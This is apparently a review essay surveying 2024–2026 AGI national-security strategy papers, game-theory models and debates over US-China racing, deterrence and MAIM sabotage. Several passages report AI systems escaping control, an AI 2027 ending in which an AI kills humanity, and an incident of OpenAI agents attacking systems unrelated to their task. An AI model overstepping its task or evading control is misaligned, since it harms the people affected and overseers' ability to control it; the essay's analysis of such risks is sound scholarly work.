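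The exercises are good evidence of the gaps that experienced people notice when they have to make a decision, but much weaker evidence of what a rogue AI would do, because RAND's staff wrote the scenarios. Attribution dominated the Robot Insurgency discussions partly because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. The team also changed details between runs, and Smith and colleagues postpone judging which policies are best until they have enough runs to compare. Girven fairly describes the series in the initiative's newsletter as evidence of how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty.

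### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues leave out the details that the players argued over and reduce the race to a few quantities. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Two suspects in separate rooms can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

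In the AGI version, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict.

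Abraham and colleagues use only letters, so these numbers are illustrative. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. When both countries keep to the baseline pace, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus the cost, and its rival expects 4, minus the same cost. When both accelerate, their chances are equal again and each expects 6 minus the cost. The table lists country 1's payoff first, then country 2's.

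| Choices | Small danger (c = 1) | Large danger (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Country 1 accelerates alone | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

With the small danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by accelerating whether its rival is careful (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. With the large danger, a country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful (6 against 5), but to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate (3 against 1). This is a coordination game, because mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate to reach mutual care, which is better for both.

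The dilemma exists when c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost of the danger, c. Here that gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. The dilemma also disappears if acceleration does little to improve a country's chance of winning. If it raised that chance only from 50 to 60 percent, the gain would be 0.8, which is less than even the small cost.

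Real governments can revise their choices as they go, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other accelerates even once. In one example, the danger is small, and in every round without AGI a country earns 1 when both are careful, 0.5 when both accelerate and 2 when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 to a country and breaking it is worth about 11. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it 7.25, so the agreement collapses.

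Cooperation in the model is thus easiest while AGI seems far away, but governments that think AGI is distant may see no reason to negotiate. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for the United States and China to verify each other's actions.

They call the model mathematically neutral, but its results depend on their assumptions. For example, they assume that the danger is no greater when both countries race than when one does, which they list among the model's limits. If the danger counted as 3 with one country racing and more than 5 with both, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that governments, not companies, set the pace.

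Changing the moves available to the players also changes the outcome. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in Root's model, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Models like these can show what follows from a set of beliefs about the race and which belief most affects the result, but they do not provide evidence for those beliefs.

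### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes that the United States be able to survive the arrival of AGI however the race turns out. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, and the word "rideout" recalls nuclear planning, where a force that can ride out an attack can absorb it and still respond. Such forces made the superpower rivalry more stable because neither side had to strike first for fear of losing its weapons.

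The strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter enemy weapons that improve quickly with the help of AI. Frelinger and Mueller consider it dangerous in itself to believe that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Their priority is to avoid a disaster during the race and keep as many options as possible open afterward, and they offer no plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

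This fits well with Burdette and Demelash's variables. A rival has less reason to attack an AI program that it cannot cripple, and a country that can defend itself against an AGI-armed opponent has less reason to start a preventive war. In the prisoner's dilemma, resilience would raise the payoff for coming second. If that payoff rose from 2 to 7 in the example with the small danger, a country would no longer gain by accelerating against a careful rival. But if only the United States became more resilient, Rideout might make defeat less frightening without ending the race. China would still have its old incentive to accelerate, and once it did, the United States would still do better to accelerate too.

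The strategy's weak point is that the defenses may not keep up. Cold War planners knew roughly what a nuclear warhead could do to a missile silo, but nobody knows what an AGI-designed weapon could do. If the leader's weapons improved every few weeks, a slower country might be preparing for the wrong attack. The strategy is more convincing for familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks on data centers and power grids.

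Another RAND paper, published in July 2026, also treats resilience as a source of national advantage, but places much of it outside the national security system. Firms, infrastructure operators and local governments would contribute, as they did in civil defense and in preparations against terrorism after September 11.

### CNAS and other institutes

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a long report, *Superpowers and AGI*. It assumes that AGI exists or is about to exist and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. Its stated method is "informed speculation", guided by the history of US-China rivalry and of international relations.

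CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The owner would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to be worth its cost for each valuable task, compared with other ways of doing it. This conversion might sometimes fail. For example, a military that already has adequate software for planning supply routes would gain little from an expensive system that does the job slightly better.

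The report describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power. AGI could raise economic growth, give a country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or cause political upheaval at home and abroad. The last two could hurt the country that built it. The choices for Washington and Beijing would also change over four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart, because there may be no single, visible moment when AGI arrives.

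CNAS also examines whether China is racing for AGI. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. This is a problem for the two-player models, in which both countries have the same goal. If China cares more about spreading useful AI through its economy, Americans may be largely mistaken in believing that China is racing them to AGI.

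Some of the recommendations are nevertheless confrontational. CNAS wants the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Such an intervention comes close to the kind of preventive action that Burdette and Demelash studied, although it could also mean sanctions or sabotage. Preparing to copy or steal the technology makes sense only if a country can still catch up after losing the race. CNAS also recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

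Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations is more cautious about the technology in *The AI Balance of Power*. He writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if larger models and more data continue to bring predictable gains, but that it is "not a given". He is also less inclined to treat governments as the only players. US companies invested over $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do.

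The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons supports his argument. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while its model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A country in Abraham and colleagues' model chooses between a baseline and an accelerated pace, but a government in the Pentagon's position cannot simply make that choice.

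*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, comes closer to RAND's position. It concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. A workshop can show which possibilities informed people won't rule out, but this one is not evidence that any of them is more probable. Its conclusion suggests that Mitre and Predd's case for early planning appeals beyond the United States.

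### Does the first mover stay ahead?

Much of the disagreement among these reports is about whether rivals would eventually catch up, as they did with earlier technologies, or whether the leader could entrench itself permanently. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses a computer simulation to investigate when each would happen. Two patterns appear across a wide range of assumptions. In one, the gap closes because technology spreads or the leader cannot build factories and data centers fast enough to exploit its advantage. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance.

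Customers and profits can produce the feedback even without AI that improves itself. A leader with more customers collects more data and can train better systems, which attract more customers. It can also spend its profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot afford. This weakens a common objection to the first-mover argument, that a lasting lead requires an intelligence explosion. But the simulation cannot show which pattern the real economy would follow, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how quickly rivals would copy an AGI.

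The simulation also indicates that a follower gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. For a government, that means investing early, before it knows whether the lead will last. The finding is more worrying if the follower's action is an attack. A government has a reason to strike soon if it expects the gap to become permanent but can wait if it expects the gap to close, so a wrong economic forecast could start a war.

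CNAS and RAND's modelers disagree less than their reports' titles suggest. CNAS doubts that AGI automatically brings power, and RAND's simulation includes conditions under which it does not. The sharper disagreement is about policy. Frelinger and Mueller would prepare for either outcome, while an official sure of a lasting first-mover advantage would want the money for getting through the transition spent on winning instead. Players in the Two Moonshots exercises were similarly divided, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a new AGI gave its owner a durable advantage.

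## Strategy documents published by their own authors

The best-known argument that the first country to build superintelligence would stay ahead appeared on its author's own website. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released it in June 2024 as a 165-page series of essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He thanks friends for comments on drafts, but he chose these readers and was free to ignore their comments. Later that month, Axios (2024) condensed the essays into ten points for a general audience in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*.

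### From a capability forecast to military dominance

Aschenbrenner counts AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add about as much again by getting more out of the same hardware. Together they make a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He adds the gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an advance he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high school student. Another jump of that size would produce AGI by 2027, an outcome he calls "strikingly plausible". The comparison with schoolchildren is much looser than the measured growth in computing power, since a model can write like a good student and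 still be unable to manage a month-long project.

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers in 2024. He calculates that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million, and soon at many times human speed. He assumes that this million-fold increase in effort would make algorithms improve only ten times faster, which would fit ten years of improvement into one. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, so algorithms would become 100,000 times more efficient in a single year.

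He considers several things that could prevent this, and takes the shortage of chips for experiments most seriously, because a hundred million automated researchers would have to share the same computers. He answers that they would waste much less computing power. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the amount most projects need by a factor of three to ten. He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort is so valuable. It is a good objection, because academics have plenty of ideas and few chips, and the automated researchers would be in roughly the same position.

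This step now looks less speculative. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as happening across the industry. That supports Aschenbrenner's mechanism, but not yet his figure of a decade's progress in a year.

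Aschenbrenner makes the military claim in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. His main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than ten years, each year would bring more than a decade of ordinary progress, and a country two or three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's.

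Aschenbrenner extends the argument to nuclear powers. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable nuclear weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion were fast enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down an enemy's forces.

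The Gulf War is a poor guide here. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years buying its equipment and training with it. Superintelligence would give a country weapon designs, but somebody would still have to build the weapons. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories for this, so his argument requires rapid progress in robotics as well as in software. The hacking scenario doesn't need factories, but Fearon objects that a defender can disconnect its critical systems.

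### Keeping a lead over China

Aschenbrenner did not think the United States would win by default. In 2024 China could already make chips that cost perhaps two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, an expense he thought a determined government could afford. Over the previous decade China had also added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. It lagged in algorithms, but American laboratories were so badly protected that he expected Chinese spies to steal what it needed. He therefore wanted the US government to secure the laboratories at once, keep the largest data centers in the United States and, by 2027 or 2028, run some kind of AGI project itself.

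He wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly for safety. A country that far ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". He dismissed an early treaty because either side could secretly restart work and gain a decisive advantage within months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

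The plan depends on China waiting for that offer, but the more Beijing believes Aschenbrenner's account of what superintelligence can do, the more reason it has to stop the United States from building it. He admits in a footnote that a country falling behind would have a big incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before the rival could use superintelligence to develop missile defenses or drones. He also notes that forecasts for AGI and for a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, both pointed to about 2027.

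Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with AI risk, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford developed this difficulty into a general objection. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take two assumptions from the case for racing and ask what else follows from them. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. From these they derive three dangers:

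1. War. A rival that expects to become defenseless has good reason to attack first. It would hold back only if it did not understand what was coming, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. Ignorance contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, in which case American victory is far from certain.
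2. Loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state could not control it. And only very rapid progress would give one country a decisive advantage, since slower progress would leave others time to catch up. Rapid progress is also when control is hardest to keep.
3. Concentration of power. Whoever commanded such a system would have the means to escape elections, courts and every other check at home. A secret, hurried project would make this more likely.

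Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. The same situation arises in Abraham and colleagues' model when the added danger is large. The remedy is a way for each side to check what the other is doing.

The argument works well against someone who accepts both assumptions in full. An advocate of racing can still reply that the leader could control its system and that the rival would be too cautious to attack, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's position. He and his critics also disagree about whether inspectors could catch a cheater in time. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That was plausible in 2024, but if companies now improve their models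 with the same models they sell to customers, as Amodei describes, an inspector would need to know what the chips in a data center are doing, which is much harder than finding the data center.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment on a personal blog, checks Aschenbrenner's predictions whose dates have passed and rates those about computing and energy above those about politics. He had expected the US government to tighten security, but it loosened export controls and approved commercial deals. This matters for his strategy because turning AGI into a two-year American lead depends on governments doing what he recommends.

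Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, reports that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. Such a fund attracts clients if they come to share its manager's expectations. It also loses their money if he is wrong about chips and electricity, so he had a reason to be careful about those subjects. No investor could penalize him for a mistake about nuclear submarines. The fund is therefore a reason to look for independent evidence on the military claim, but it does not refute the claim.

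### AI 2027 as a scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published *AI 2027* on the web. It presents a similar forecast as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills humanity. In the other, it slows down, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

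A scenario can show how events might reinforce one another. The theft, for example, makes American officials less willing to slow down when evidence of danger appears. But each added event makes the whole sequence less probable, while vivid detail tends to make it seem more probable to readers. *AI 2027* is best read as an illustration of the race that Aschenbrenner described, with more attention to how it could go wrong. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI and so has a reputational stake in the subject, though it doesn't sell AI models.

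### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) accept much of Aschenbrenner's technical forecast but reject the strategy he built on it. They ask readers to imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times to supply the labor of a million researchers. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. These are nearly Aschenbrenner's numbers. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that let such a process run at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that no rival would stand by while it did so.

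A rival would be in danger whatever happened. If the project succeeded, its owner could dominate everyone else, and if its owner lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country a monopoly of power, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of possible actions runs from the quietest to the most violent:

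- Espionage against AI companies' messages, devices and buildings.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model or its training data, or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks on data centers, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attacks on the same targets, which they consider probably unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

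Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the "default" because they believe states can already sabotage rivals' AI projects and cannot prevent rivals from sabotaging theirs. They argue that nobody can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They use the same reasoning against a government crash program like the one a congressional commission recommended in November 2024. Satellites could easily see such a site, and China would have every reason to attack it before it produced anything.

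*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects leaving developers alone, because that would put dangerous systems in the hands of terrorists. It also rejects a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. It proposes deterrence, controls to keep chips and models from terrorists, and investment in domestic chip factories and military AI.

To keep deterrence from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a facility is running ordinary services. The inspectors might be AI systems that protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complies. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary. They intend it to give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that refuses them invites sabotage.

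The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear missile attack, which is easy to detect. Under MAIM, it must act before the rival has attacked, based on an estimate of what a training run will produce. Sabotage may also only delay the danger. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged Iran's enrichment equipment without ending the program.

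Covert sabotage is also a flawed deterrent, because a threat can only discourage someone who knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that look like ordinary bugs, which is possible because training runs often go wrong anyway. A company hit by such an attack might just start again. The attacker might not know whether the attack had worked, and so might escalate.

### The exchange over MAIM

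RAND published a commentary on March 13, 2025, within days of the paper's release. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who all work on strategy and war, examined the paper's proposals, above all MAIM, and what they would mean for AI policy. The paper therefore received attention from specialists faster than any journal could have arranged it. A new specialist journal, *SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment*, later reprinted both texts, adding them to the scholarly record after each already had readers.

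Much of the debate that followed was about what a government can observe. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that MAIM has an "observability problem". A state that watches for large data centers could miss an advance that came from a better algorithm, leaving its rival undeterred. It could also mistake harmless work for a rush to build superintelligence and attack without cause, starting the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

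The other main objection concerned escalation. Mazarr argued in a later essay for RAND that conventional strikes would not be enough. If he is right, the threats at the top of the escalation ladder are not believable, because a government would be threatening nuclear war to stop a research project. The threats lower down, hacking and bribery, remain believable but may not stop a determined state.

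Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers the same month as Arnold's article. "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" argues that MAIM may be imperfect, but a race or an unenforceable treaty would be worse. This is a reasonable answer to someone who demands certainty from deterrence. It is less effective against Mazarr, who instead proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, together with making each country better able to withstand a shock.

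None of the objections led Hendrycks and his coauthors to abandon MAIM. Some critics thought the original paper underestimated the problems of observation and escalation, though it had acknowledged both and proposed inspections and a clear ladder of escalation. The exchange changed the critics' arguments more. Mazarr worked out his alternative, and Mueller went on to write the Rideout strategy with David Frelinger. Mueller and Frelinger want to make the American AI industry hard to cripple, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM, since MAIM depends on both countries' projects remaining vulnerable.

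Public criticism did part of a referee's job. Qualified readers found weak points in the nuclear analogy and signed their criticism, which anonymous referees do not do. But a referee reads a manuscript before publication, and an editor can refuse to print it until the author has dealt with the problem. The claim that MAIM is already the default reached officials and journalists in its original form, and people who read only the first paper could not tell that specialists disputed it. The authors could also choose which critics to answer and where. AI Frontiers is a publication of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. It deserves some credit for printing Arnold's criticism of its own director, but an editor with no connection to either side would have been better placed to judge whether the reply answered that criticism.

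Each of the three authors had an interest in the subject. Hendrycks's organization exists to reduce risks from AI, and he has advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Schmidt has invested in AI and in military drones. Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and had contracts with the Pentagon. Their recommendation that the government buy more military AI could have benefited Schmidt and Wang directly, which is a reason to examine it closely. It is less clear what either would gain from the claim that a rival will sabotage a giant American data center. That claim might well frighten investors, and the evidence for or against it comes from military and intelligence affairs.

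### OpenAI's interviews with officials

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI could affect relations between states. It is based partly on interviews with senior figures in national security, science and economics. The acknowledgments list 18 people, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and three people who have written about AGI elsewhere (Kahl, Horowitz and RAND's president, Jason Matheny).

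These experts did not agree on a strategy, and none expressed confidence that they could predict what AI would do or that anyone knew the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought AI's effect on the armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed it.

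Pruet and colleagues respond with a list of unanswered questions, grouped by three ways AI could alter relations between states: by changing what armed force can do, which resources make a country powerful, and how well governments understand one another. For example, if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, a century of progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Aschenbrenner expected the same compression, but Pruet and colleagues present it as a possibility to investigate, and they point out that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

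They also describe when a country that is behind would want to attack. If AI improves gradually with more computing power, the weaker side can accept its position, because an attack would do it more harm than good. If a small increase in computing power suddenly makes AI much more capable, the weaker side may prefer to strike before that happens. An intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary in others. The stability that MAIM is meant to provide and the danger that Katzke and Futerman fear therefore both depend on how AI improves. Burdette and Demelash had to make an assumption about this, but an AI company might be able to measure it.

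Pruet and colleagues also lend some support to Arnold's objection. They suggest that researchers in a small data center could use AI to make important discoveries that an adversary would find almost impossible to detect. They propose two measures that governments could track: how much useful AI output a country can produce continuously, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency. A government could use these measures to help estimate a rival's strength, but not to learn what the rival had discovered.

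OpenAI sells AI and wants governments as customers and partners. Pruet and colleagues urge officials to gain direct experience of AI and treat AI companies as indispensable sources of information, which serves that interest. But they also admit deep uncertainty, which is not obviously good for sales, and quote researchers who think AI might even slow science down. The more practical worry is that they do not explain how they chose the 18 interviewees, one of whom was OpenAI's chief economist, or how many held each view. Ten people read the manuscript, nine of them from OpenAI. A journal would probably have asked for an account of the interviews and would certainly have looked for readers outside the company.

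### Amodei on slowing down

In an essay of October 2024, Amodei sided with those who wanted a decisive lead, calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman cite the essay as an example of the case for racing. By September 2026 he wanted the leading companies to slow down. He was persuaded by the acceleration of AI research and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

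His plan in that first essay had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On November 30 he followed it with a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the field as a whole. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

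Anthropic took some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

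This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to improve safety, but with a much smaller lead. Aschenbrenner thought a country two months ahead could not safely slow down at all. Amodei believes it can, if it keeps advanced chips from China and if other companies also slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply published two days later, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Neither shows how long a delay the advantage would allow. A six-week delay is safe on almost any estimate, but the delay of a year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

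Amodei has a clear commercial interest, since the essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, when the first essay appeared, that the company asking for a slower race was in the lead. A limit on speed can protect the leader, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

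Some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he rejects the idea that obeying an AI law should protect a company from being sued. A firm that wanted regulation only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. His interest is a good reason to have someone independent set the speed limit and check that companies obey it. Whether a limit would make AI safer is a separate question, and Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Amodei doesn't fully argue it. Amodei states that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz, who doubts that anyone yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, finds little support for that claim in the essay.

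## Commissioned essays by international relations scholars

Several established international relations scholars have written about AGI, usually because a research institute commissioned essays from them. Perry World House, where Michael Horowitz is faculty director, published two sets of essays in the fall of 2025, the first with RAND. James Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are well known for their work in refereed journals, wrote about AGI for these commissioned collections. Fearon's 1995 article in International Organization is one of the field's standard explanations of why states go to war. In 2023 the same journal published Vaynman and Volpe's study of technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

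### How the two collections came about

RAND's AGI initiative and Perry World House commissioned the five papers in the September collection by Kreps and colleagues to gather views on how competition over AGI would affect stability between states. Horowitz, Natalia Henry and Emma Borden edited the collection with Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, whose list of five national security problems Fearon discusses in his paper. The volume opens with RAND's usual promise of quality assurance, but the editors changed little in the papers and name no outside reviewers, so the contributors may not have had to answer objections before publication.

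The November essays came out of a conference that Perry World House held on October 6 and 7, 2025, with partial funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Henry and Shattuck (2025) summarize the discussions in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. A repost under the same title by Salisbury CND (2025), a British peace group, lists eleven accompanying essays. Only three have AGI in the title, although the conference had a panel on the subject. The others deal mostly with existing military AI and how to govern it. The three AGI essays appeared on November 24, and none mentions any review.

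### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

Fearon concludes that AGI would not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. He reasons that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a very weak one is dangerous to invade. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from conquest. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

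AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps could fail, and since no government could rehearse the attack, even an AGI would have no real data for estimating the attack's chance of success. Hacking the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

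A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a bomb can travel by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders and could move small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

Fearon also sets general limits on what any machine could do. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict an attack route that the enemy general chose by tossing a coin in private. It might design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to agree on thousands of details before factories could build it and an army could use it. Without such limits, he thinks, the debate turns into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything, no defense would work, and racing for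 it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that a lead in AGI would allow one nuclear power to conquer another. Countries that hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities might preserve deterrence, but they would make theft, accidents and false alarms more likely. Fearon accepts that such countermeasures could be dangerous. He also makes an exception for an AGI that could control people's minds, though he considers that fanciful.

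He is more worried about individuals and small groups, who might use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread propaganda that destroys trust in public institutions. He thinks one of Mitre and Predd's five problems, the danger from nonexperts, deserves more attention. He thinks two others, wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. He has no considered view on whether AI systems might pursue goals of their own.

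Rendall and colleagues object to this last omission in their October 2026 paper, which is mainly about the dangers of a race to superintelligence. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. They think he uses this difficulty to discount the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They also suggest that humans asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas asking how humans might defeat them.

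Rendall and colleagues are right that ignorance about superintelligence is no evidence of safety. But they give no reason to think that a machine could find every submarine at once. Their comparison with gorillas would support almost any claim about what a superintelligence could do, and Fearon wanted to rule out that kind of argument. The two papers are mostly about different dangers. Fearon asks what a government could do to its rivals with an AGI that obeys it, while Rendall and colleagues are most afraid of an AGI that doesn't obey. Their advice is similar, since both papers argue that a race to be first would be a mistake.

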